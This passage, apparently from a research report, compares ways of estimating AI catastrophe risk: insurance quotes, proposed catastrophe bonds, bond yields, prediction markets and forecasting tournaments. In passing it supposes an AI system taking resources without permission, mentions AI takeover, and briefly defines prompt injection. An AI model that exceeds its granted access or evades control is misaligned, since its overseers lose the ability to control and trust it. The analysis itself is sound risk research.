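Trout proposes a law that would avoid this problem by requiring the few most advanced developers to insure themselves against a short list of named catastrophes. Insurers couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, or failures caused by large numbers of AI agents acting at once. After talking with insurers, he concludes that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects that none would offer cover well above $500 million.

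At the quoted rate, an AI policy with a $300 million limit would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, or 6% to 10% of the limit. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and technology errors-and-omissions insurance costs 0.3% to 3%. US nuclear sites with one reactor pay an average of 0.22%, so the AI policy would cost 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover.

The premium can be converted to a probability with the same formulas as for reactors. If 58% of the premium is left for claims, as Denenberg assumed, and there is no risk load, the probability is 3.5% to 5.8% a year. But an insurer would surely charge extra for a risk this poorly understood. Catastrophe bonds have sold at risk multiples of roughly 2 to 5, and a proposal for AI bonds assumes 5 to 7.

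| Assumption | Premium of 6% | Premium of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 58% left for claims, no risk load | 3.5% (1 in 29) | 5.8% (1 in 17) |
| Risk multiple of 2 | 3.0% (1 in 33) | 5.0% (1 in 20) |
| Risk multiple of 5 | 1.2% (1 in 83) | 2.0% (1 in 50) |
| Risk multiple of 7 | 0.9% (1 in 117) | 1.4% (1 in 70) |

Multiples of 5 to 7 imply a chance of about 0.9% to 2% a year that a given developer becomes liable for a few hundred million dollars of harm from a catastrophe on the list. Such an event is closer to a large industrial accident than to human extinction. If five developers each had this chance independently, the probability that at least one of them would have such a loss in a given year would be 4% to 10%.

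The chance of a catastrophe is higher than the table implies, for two reasons. First, as with reactor policies, claims below the policy limit must be more frequent to justify the same premium. Second, a liability insurer pays only if the developer is legally responsible. If courts held the developer responsible for half of the listed catastrophes, the catastrophes would happen twice as often as the insurer paid.

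The evidence for the 6% to 10% figure is very thin. Trout doesn't name the insurers or say how many he spoke to. They were describing a policy that nobody had sold, under a law that didn't exist, and he writes only that some insurers "might" offer it. Elsewhere in the article, he expects insurers willing to cover catastrophic AI risks to ask for more than 10% of the limit. An insurer that names a price in conversation loses nothing if the price is wrong, which removes the main reason for trusting premiums as estimates. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI cover, although it didn't fund the research.

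A few weeks after September 11, 2001, Chicago's airports received a quote for terrorism cover of 4.6% of the limit, not far below the bottom of the AI range. That price mostly reflected fear and a shortage of capital. The AI figure could be inflated in the same way, in which case even a risk multiple of 7 would be too low and the true chance would be below 0.9%.

There is not yet enough experience to settle the matter. Five developers that each operated for four years would have an 84% chance of no payout of this kind if the annual risk were 0.9% per developer, and still a 30% chance if it were 5.8%.

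### Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

Investors might provide cover for AI catastrophes if insurers won't sell enough of it. In January 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal for AI developers to issue catastrophe bonds, like those used for hurricanes, and pay investors an annual coupon.

The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds a return for investors of 4 to 6 times that amount. This produces a coupon of 10% to 14%, or a risk multiple of 5 to 7 as defined in this report. The article suggests that five developers could each afford about $10 million a year for cover, since the leading laboratories already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Dividing the $50 million total by coupons of 14% and 10% gives roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

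No investor has accepted this price, and the 2% is an assumption that no model or record supports. Changing it changes everything else.

| Assumed expected loss | Coupon at a multiple of 5 to 7 | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% to 7% | $710 million to $1 billion |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | $360 million to $500 million |
| 4% | 20% to 28% | $180 million to $250 million |

Citing the coupon as evidence that the market expects a 2% loss would therefore be circular. The 0.9% to 2% range derived from Trout's conversations isn't independent support either, because that conversion uses the risk multiple from the bond proposal.

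The meaning of the 2% also depends on how developers issue the bonds. If five developers each have their own bond with a 2% annual chance of total loss, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one bond is lost in a given year is about 10%. If all five share one bond with the same 2% chance, the annual risk per developer is about 0.4%.

AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger, and each would make the bond's price an estimate of something different.

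| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback | What the price would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Payments match legal responsibility | Victims and investors could wait years | The chance of a catastrophe and a successful lawsuit |
| A measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set level without permission | Fast payment | It's hard to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe | The chance of the measured event, whether or not it does much harm |
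| Total losses from AI across the industry | No dispute over which developer is to blame | Careless developers share the cost with careful ones | The chance of large losses from any source, including many small ones |

The article suggests combining them, so that the money goes into escrow when the measured event occurs and to victims once a court confirms who is liable. That would protect investors from false alarms, but the price would then reflect only disasters that met both conditions. Jamaica's hurricane bond paid nothing after a destructive storm for a similar reason.

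To reward careful developers, AI Frontiers would add to each coupon a surcharge based on an independent safety index, which would use assessments from evaluators such as METR. If the surcharge followed a fixed formula, differences between developers' coupons would reflect the formula and the evaluators' judgment. Only the part of the price that investors were free to set would show their own view of the risk.

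Investors would also want a higher return on an AI bond than on a hurricane bond with the same expected loss. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market, so hurricane bonds help diversify a portfolio. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a payout would probably also push down the shares of AI companies, so investors would lose on both the bond and the shares. They could hedge by betting against technology shares, but that costs money. The multiples of 2 to 5 from natural disasters are therefore probably too low for converting the price of an AI bond into a probability.

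A related design, the AI risk bond, is meant for the failures of present-day systems, such as confident false answers where accuracy matters. Its designers think outsiders can't estimate the risks of AI in advance, so they would let each developer choose the event that triggers payment. Investors would rely on standard tests by accredited auditors and demand a higher yield from a developer whose trigger was vague or too narrow.

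This could encourage developers to describe their risks more openly, but it would make the yields very hard to compare. A developer might pay a low yield because its systems are safe or because it chose an event that will almost never happen. Developers know more about their own systems than investors do, and could use that knowledge when choosing triggers. The bonds AI Frontiers describes would give better estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, provided all developers used the same trigger.

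### What a refusal to insure reveals

AI Frontiers argues that if AI catastrophe bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, it would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators have assumed. It could be, but insurers and investors also turn down risks for reasons largely unrelated to how probable they are.

One reason insurers may exclude a risk is that they can't tell how probable it is. Suppose an insurer considers annual chances of 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible. The average is 3.7%, so it would have to charge almost four times as much as it would if it were sure of the middle figure. A developer that believed the true chance was 0.1% would think that price far too high and not buy. They would fail to agree even though the insurer hadn't concluded that the risk was high.

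Correlated losses can have the same effect. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a $10 million policy and a 1% annual chance of a full claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million in a typical year and would have more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that hits all of them at once. Each customer's risk is still 1% and the insurer's expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. An insurer might sell the first set of policies and refuse to sell any of the second. Doyle's remark in October that Marsh wanted to understand "how these risks aggregate" suggests that this is a concern in the industry.

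A shortage of capital is a less convincing explanation for a limit as low as $500 million. Trout puts the spare capital of US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and some airlines have policies several times larger than $500 million. Capital that its owners will risk on AI seems to be scarce. Private insurers also provide at most $500 million in liability cover for a US reactor site, after almost seventy years of experience and at a far lower price. A limit of that size is therefore compatible with very different levels of risk.

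Sometimes there is no market price because developers don't buy cover from outside insurers. Trout expects the largest technology companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries, as many big corporations do, unless a law prevents it. A smaller developer may see little point in paying for $2 billion of cover if losing a fraction of that would bankrupt it, since the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

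History also gives little support to the idea that refusal means high risk. Insurers at first offered no cover for nuclear plants, and affordable terrorism cover was very hard to find after September 11. In both cases, insurers began to sell more cover only after the government intervened. Since then, the US has had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years and no certified terrorist attack in more than two decades. Trout adds the example of the Y2K bug, a fault in how older software stored dates. In the 1990s, insurers tried hard to exclude it and pressed their customers to fix it, and there were few serious failures on January 1, 2000. Those repairs, like the improvements at reactors and airports, may partly explain why so little went wrong, so these cases don't prove that the insurers were wrong to worry.

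Insurers are slightly more likely to refuse to cover AI catastrophes if the risk is high. Suppose they would refuse 95% of the time if the risk were high, and 80% of the time if it were low but nobody could measure it. Someone who thought these cases equally likely should, after a refusal, put the chance that the risk is high at 54%. The 95% and 80% are invented, but a refusal should change the estimate only a little whenever insurers would probably have refused in either case.

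Insurers' behavior would be more informative if the government promised to pay all losses above, say, $100 million, because that would remove most of the danger of bankruptcy without making a catastrophe less likely. If insurers then sold coverage for the first $100 million cheaply, their earlier refusal must have come mainly from fear of the largest losses. If they still asked for 10% of the limit, it would be more reasonable to conclude that they thought the risk was high, or at least couldn't rule it out.

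### Whether insurers can price individual AI companies

Even if insurers sold this cover, they might charge a careful developer the same as a reckless one. Schwarcz and Wolff base this objection on cyber insurers, who tend to set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. Frontier AI is newer than cyber risk and changes faster, and most of the people who understand it work for the companies that would buy the insurance.

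The law makes the problem worse, because a liability premium depends on what courts will award as well as on what goes wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, mainly requires companies to report risks and safeguards, and it caps financial penalties at $1 million. If a future law made developers strictly liable for catastrophes, premiums could rise steeply without the systems becoming any more dangerous.

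Trout accepts that pricing individual developers will be hard, but points out that a government agency would face the same difficulty. He also argues that insurers don't need precise prices. They can make cover conditional on good practice, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step. An AI insurer could require defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Crude measures such as a company's size and the industries it serves have also been enough to keep cyber insurers' claims in line with their premiums. Premiums based on size would at least make it more expensive to deploy risky systems widely.

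This is a reasonable defense of insurance as a way to reduce harm, which is Trout's main subject, but it supports insurance prices as estimates of probability less well. If premiums depend on revenue, two developers with the same revenue pay the same amount even if one is ten times more likely to cause a disaster, so the price can only represent the industry's average risk.

Cyber insurers can check their estimate of the average loss because they have many customers and receive claims every year. Insurers of frontier AI would have perhaps five customers. If each had a 1% to 2% annual chance of a full claim, the first claim would come after ten to twenty years on average, and until then the insurers would have to set prices without any claims data.

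Trout hopes developers would solve this by forming a mutual insurer, which they would own together. It could borrow their engineers to model the risks. American reactor owners did something similar. Such an insurer would know much more about the technology than an outside company. But its estimates would come from people whose employers pay the premiums, and its prices would depend on the same kind of scenario models researchers are already building.

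## Interest rates, prediction markets and forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

Nobody could collect on insurance against human extinction, so some economists have looked at long-term interest rates instead of insurance prices. People who lend money for thirty years are counting on being alive to spend it. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are another possible source of estimates. The most direct estimates come from panels of forecasters, who give probabilities without staking money on them.

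### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should push up interest rates whether people expect it to make them rich or to kill them. By transformative AI they mean AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They developed the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The argument rests on a standard equation:

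r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate over a given period, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. The variable g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how much people dislike being poor in some years and rich in others.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders.

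A 5% annual chance that everyone dies adds about 5 percentage points to ρ, which raises the real interest rate from 3% to about 8%. Raising expected growth from 2% to 7% would have the same effect, so one can't tell from the rate alone whether investors fear extinction or expect faster growth.

Safe AI that speeds up growth and AI that causes extinction have similar effects on interest rates because extra money is worth little in both cases. At 30% growth, people consume almost fourteen times as much after ten years, so with σ at 1 an extra dollar is worth about a fourteenth as much as it is today. After extinction it is worth nothing. In Chow and colleagues' full model, which includes uncertainty about when transformative AI arrives, the 30-year real rate is 5.8% if the technology is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone.

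The arrival date matters much more. The table shows how far the model's 30-year real rate rises under different forecasts, assuming that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise brings 30% growth.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
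| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

At the end of 2022 the 30-year US real interest rate was 1.6%, and in the data Chow and colleagues used, real rates had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong.

This is a reasonable argument that investors in 2022 weren't expecting transformative AI within ten years, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller probabilities. Even with no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a rate of 2.8%, more than a percentage point above the actual rate. An error of that size could easily hide an effect of half a point.

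The extinction risks most forecasters have in mind would be even harder to detect. A 5% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.07% a year and would add about 0.07 percentage points to the real interest rate. The 30-year real rate rose by 2 percentage points in 2022 alone, a rise that Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

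The evidence for the extinction half of the argument is also thinner. Chow and colleagues show that higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth in four countries, but they found essentially no research on interest rates and extinction risk. The best substitute was research on individuals, such as the finding that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. That supports the idea that people who expect to die soon save less, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on a national interest rate.

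### Who would profit from being right

Prices become accurate when people with better information can make money by correcting them. An investor who thinks rates are too low can bet against long-term government bonds. According to Chow and colleagues, a 3-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60%.

An investor who fears extinction can profit from betting on it only if others become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. Chow and colleagues reply that the bet would fail only if an AI takeover were very sudden and the market ignored the danger until the end. This reply is more convincing for growth than for extinction, because rapid growth would show up in wages and profits for years, whereas the evidence of an approaching extinction could remain ambiguous until it was too late to trade on.

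Someone who expects extinction could also borrow for thirty years and spend the money now. But lenders want collateral and regular payments, so few people could borrow enough to affect government bond prices.

People who fear a catastrophe that would leave them alive but much poorer save more as a precaution, and they value a safe bond that will still pay afterward. A rise in the perceived chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity could therefore lower interest rates, even though a rise in the perceived chance of extinction should raise them. If investors worried about both, the two effects could cancel out.

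Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the growth half of the argument because economic growth "is not really one thing". People have less reason to save if AI only makes existing goods cheaper, but they may save more if they expect it to produce something they badly want and can't buy yet, such as a treatment that adds decades to their lives.

### What bond yields do when a new AI model comes out

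Real rates have risen since the start of the decade, but apparently not because of AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, report that many estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real rate to which the US economy tends to return, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. They studied market moves immediately after AI news and found that this news doesn't explain the increase.

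*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies the same approach, called an event study, to the release dates of AI models. Investors learn something about the pace of AI progress from a new model, so if Chow and colleagues are right, good news about that pace should raise long-term yields (the annual return on a bond at its current price). The paper's latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields on US government bonds instead fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

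Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the falls could be due to chance by comparing the release dates with random dates in the same year. They also classed a release as good news if users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their expected date for artificial general intelligence earlier, and as bad news if they moved it later. The falls were concentrated around the good-news releases.

In the study's simplest economic model, the average fall could mean that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or that they lowered their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. The second explanation is hard to believe. If the falls were permanent and added up, 30 releases would have reduced that annual probability by 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start in 2022 with an annual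 probability of at least 2.9%, which implies an almost 60% chance of extinction or abundance within thirty years, and then judge these outcomes less likely each time AI improved.

Several economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that AI growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Others think the gains will go mostly to wealthy people, who save a lot and would buy more bonds. The asset manager PIMCO, which saw a similar fall in real rates around model releases, mentions both safer government finances and precautionary saving in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*

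Theory can support either a rise or a fall in interest rates, and one economist has derived both. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that rates should rise well before the technology arrives if a household's wealth determines how much AI labor it will control. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper of his in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose when developers released open AI models, which anyone can download, and fell when they released closed ones.

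These studies are good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. They can't be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because economists don't yet agree whether a given belief about AI should raise or lower yields.

Corporate investment is also a poor measure of the probability of extinction. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer that the five largest US technology firms must expect very large profits, because they spent $380 billion on capital equipment in 2025. But a company earns those profits only if its customers survive, so it could reasonably make the same investments whether it thought the chance of extinction was 1% or 20%.

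### Why a bet on extinction can't work

A prediction-market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If "yes" costs 10 cents, people usually take the probability to be about 10%. This interpretation fails for extinction because nobody who bought "yes" could collect. Even a trader who was sure that AI would kill everyone would have no reason to buy "yes", except in the hope of reselling it at a higher price. Users of Manifold, a site that runs on play money, have created contracts on extinction anyway, but the prices are closer to the results of an opinion poll.

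The problem also affects disasters that leave many survivors. Suppose the true probability is p, and that a dollar paid after the disaster is worth s times as much to the winner as a dollar paid if nothing happens. Ignoring fees and attitudes to risk, the price of "yes" should be

price = p × s / (p × s + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and a dollar is equally useful in both cases, s is 1 and the price is 10 cents. If there is a 50% chance that the exchange survives to pay its customers, s is 0.5 and the price falls to about 5 cents. For extinction, s and the price are both zero, whatever the probability. The price can also overstate the probability. After a disaster that ruins people but leaves the exchange working, money may be worth twice as much to them as usual, and the price would be about 18 cents.

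The delay before a contract pays out also distorts its price. If a safe investment earns 4% a year, $1 in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen within ten years would pay at most 68 cents for "no", unless the exchange pays interest on the money. The price of "yes" could therefore stay as high as 32 cents without giving that person a reason to bet against it. For a one-year contract the distortion is about 4 cents, which is still larger than most estimates of the annual chance of a catastrophe.

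Trading costs matter most when the probability is near zero. In November 2026, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, which can run until the end of 2027, could bet that the company would be worth less than $1.25 trillion. "Yes" cost 2.4 cents and "no" cost 99.4 cents, a total of $1.018 for a pair that would pay $1. A trader would lose money on average by buying either side if the true probability was between 0.6% and 2.4%. That fourfold range would be a large uncertainty in an estimate of a rare disaster.

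### What people bet on in 2026

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest public prediction markets, handle billions of dollars in bets each month, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Much of that money is bet on sport, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put at 81% of volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket.

The AI contracts are mostly about competition between companies. Orrery's *AI prediction markets* lists the busiest contracts in its AI category in April 2026. In one day, people bet $307,100 on whether OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month, at a price of 8 cents, and $149,300 on whether Anthropic would, at 92 cents. The list also includes a basketball game between Detroit and Orlando, apparently by mistake, which was its busiest entry at $4.8 million.

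A few contracts come closer to AI risk. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of that month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026) and a 6% chance on the AI boom collapsing by the end of December (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026). In August, the news site PYMNTS and the trading platform Crypto.com announced a regulated market on how AI affects people and businesses (Webster, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*, 2026).

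None of these prices can be converted into the probability of a catastrophe. A developer might pause training because of a dangerous incident, a court order or a shortage of chips, and share prices can collapse without anyone being hurt.

A contract on a moderate disaster, such as an AI failure that kills 50 people, could work much better because the winners would be alive and the exchange would still be open. But the contract would need a rule for deciding when AI was the cause. If a laboratory used an AI model to help design a virus and a careless technician let it escape, traders would have to guess how the exchange would classify the deaths, and the price would partly reflect that guess.

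### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting panels avoid the payout problem because nobody has to collect winnings after a catastrophe. But they also lack the main advantage of a market, which is that people lose money when they are wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the best-known panel, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. They tried to persuade one another and then gave final estimates. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The table gives the median estimates for AI.

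| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

For the longer periods, the groups' estimates differ by a factor of six to eight, somewhat less than engineers' and insurers' estimates differed for reactors in the 1970s. Both extinction figures are below Carlsmith's original 5%, but his estimate also covered futures in which people survive but are completely disempowered.

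Selection may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who fear a technology may also be more likely to become experts in its dangers. The experts' median therefore can't be treated as the view of AI researchers in general, though selection doesn't make the experts wrong.

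In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, but discussion didn't settle their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. The definition of existential catastrophe included some outcomes short of extinction. The estimates differ by a factor of almost 170, but the institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed strongly.

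### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%.

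At a constant annual rate, a 62% probability by 2050 works out to about 4% a year, and 70% to about 5%. Both are near the low end of the 4% to 10% a year that insurers' informal quotes imply for five developers, but the events are different. A plane crash that killed 50 people because of faulty AI software would meet the panel's definition, while the insurers were discussing a developer's legal liability for a few hundred million dollars.

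The superforecasters' estimate is higher than the experts', whereas in 2022 it was lower. The two groups seem to agree that AI will probably do serious harm, and to disagree mainly about whether that harm could grow enough to kill a substantial part of humanity.

The institute asked for estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians.

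| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% in the rapid scenario is slightly below the 12% that the 2022 experts gave without assuming rapid progress. The two panels had different members, so the difference isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried.

The experts' answers imply an unusual relationship between the size of a disaster and its frequency. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the 50 deaths in the other question. Yet the experts consider the larger disaster only about 20 times rarer by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and about 100 times rarer if it is slow. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore makes a disaster between one and a half and two times rarer, whereas one plausible assumption for reactors is that each tenfold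 increase in damage makes accidents ten times rarer. The experts seem to think an AI catastrophe would differ from familiar accidents in kind as well as in size. If they are right, even a long record of small AI accidents would not allow a good estimate of its probability.

### What it means that superforecasters underestimated AI

Some of the forecasts from 2022 can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about AI performance. On average, superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred a 9.7% chance, and experts had given them 24.6%. The largest surprise was AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

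Later forecasts were also inaccurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Using AI to make the forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September.

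Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were close for most tests. Forecasters missed most clearly on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its ransomware model, where their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. An error about hacking ability matters more for estimates of risk than an error about mathematical ability.

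Superforecasters who expected slow progress should now raise their estimates of catastrophe, if they think faster progress is more dangerous. Suppose they agree with the experts that the risk is five times higher when progress is rapid, and that in 2022 they gave rapid progress a 10% chance. Their 2.13% estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 then implies a risk of about 1.5% if progress is slow and 7.6% if it is rapid. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% brings the total to 4.6%, about double. Even certainty of rapid progress would bring it only to 7.6%, below the 12% the experts gave in 2022, so on these assumptions misjudging the speed of AI can explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

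The rest of the gap concerns questions on which nobody has a track record, such as whether powerful AI systems would try to harm people and whether governments would respond in time. People who did better on the tournament's short-term questions were no more likely to hold any particular view of long-term risk. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

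That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters who learn from such questions get used to giving dramatic events low probabilities. Their good scores in years without a catastrophe, like insurers' loss ratios, are therefore weak evidence that they have estimated its probability correctly.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Those about AI progress may again show a difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the experts, but the absence of a catastrophe won't, because the superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance of reaching 2030 without one and the experts gave 99.65%.

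## The biases of each method compared across the cases

Fault trees tend to underestimate the probability of a disaster because analysts leave things out. Insurance prices tend to overestimate it when insurers recognize the risk and underestimate it when they don't. Counts of past disasters can err either way. In the table, "low" means that the method underestimates the probability.

| Method | Bias | Direction | Case that shows it | Does it apply to AI? |
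|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Omitted sequences | Low | Cable fires, which the Reactor Safety Study estimated only after Browns Ferry | Yes, more strongly, because AI harms have no common step like a core melt |
| Fault tree | Assumed independence | Low | Earthquakes that disable several safety systems | Yes, where safeguards share an underlying model |
| Fault tree | Optimistic inputs | Low | Studies that assume plants obey every safety rule | Partly, since some AI risk models assume no safeguards at all |
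| Fault tree | Makers with a stake | Usually low | The nuclear industry's reviews of reactor studies | Yes, when developers assess their own systems |
| Actuarial | Choice of event | Either | Fukushima as one accident or three | Yes, since "catastrophe" has many definitions |
| Actuarial | Pooling of unlike systems | Either | Counts that include sodium-cooled reactors | Yes, since each generation of models differs |
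| Actuarial | Changing rates | High if safety is improving, low if it is getting worse | US reactors after Three Mile Island | Yes, and the risk may be rising |
| Actuarial | Few events | High just after a disaster, low before the first | Three Mile Island, after 500 reactor-years | Yes |
| Price | Risk load | High | Airport terrorism cover after September 11 | Yes |
| Price | Caps on cover | No estimate above the cap | The $95 million limit for reactors in 1973 | Yes, at about $500 million |
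| Price | Weak competition | High | The nuclear insurance pools | Yes, since few insurers are willing |
| Price | Expected government rescue | Low | US terrorism cover since 2002 | Possibly |
| Price | Unrecognized risks | Low, sometimes zero | Terrorism cover before September 11 | Yes, in policies that don't mention AI |
| Price | No payout after extinction | Zero | Bets on human extinction | Yes, for the worst outcome |

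Reactor studies often use optimistic inputs. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that these studies assume plants always meet safety requirements, although inspectors and operators find more than a thousand violations a year. The studies also assume that plants have no design faults and that aging does no damage. But some inputs were pessimistic. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the Reactor Safety Study did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which the crew at Browns Ferry demonstrated.

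Reviewers of the nuclear studies mostly found errors in the direction that suited them. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis group's findings with those of EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's results were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. The industry team that reworked the NRC's study of near misses thought that study's results were 30 times too high. The antinuclear Union of Concerned Scientists thought the Reactor Safety Study's results were much too low.

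The reviewer's stake alone doesn't discredit the factor of 12, but the figure is hard to believe if it applies to core melts. It would put their rate at 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year, which gives only a 0.2% chance of a melt in the first 500 reactor-years. Science Applications agreed with Lewis's group that the study's error range was much too narrow, and put the shortfall at a factor of 13. That finding is more credible because it didn't depend on the reviewer's interests.

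Pooling has its largest effect when there are few events to count. Chernick and colleagues looked for accidents that had permanently closed a US power reactor and left it more contaminated than an ordinary closure would. By early 1981 there had been one, Three Mile Island, in 517 reactor-years at light-water reactors. Leaving out nine small, early reactors gives a rate of 1 in 416. Adding six reactors of other designs to the full 517 reactor-years adds only 22 more but includes a second accident, at Fermi 1, which raises the rate to 1 in 270. They didn't use the last figure because they doubted that it applied to ordinary commercial plants.

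An expected government rescue lowers the premium because an insurer charges only for losses it expects to pay itself. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of damage and the government pays 80% of everything above $200 million. A full claim would cost the insurer $360 million, so an analyst who divided the premium by $1 billion would get only 36% of the true probability. No such promise exists for AI developers, but a developer may still count on a bailout (Trout calls this "charity hazard") and would then be less willing to pay for cover.

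### Where the factor of 50 comes from

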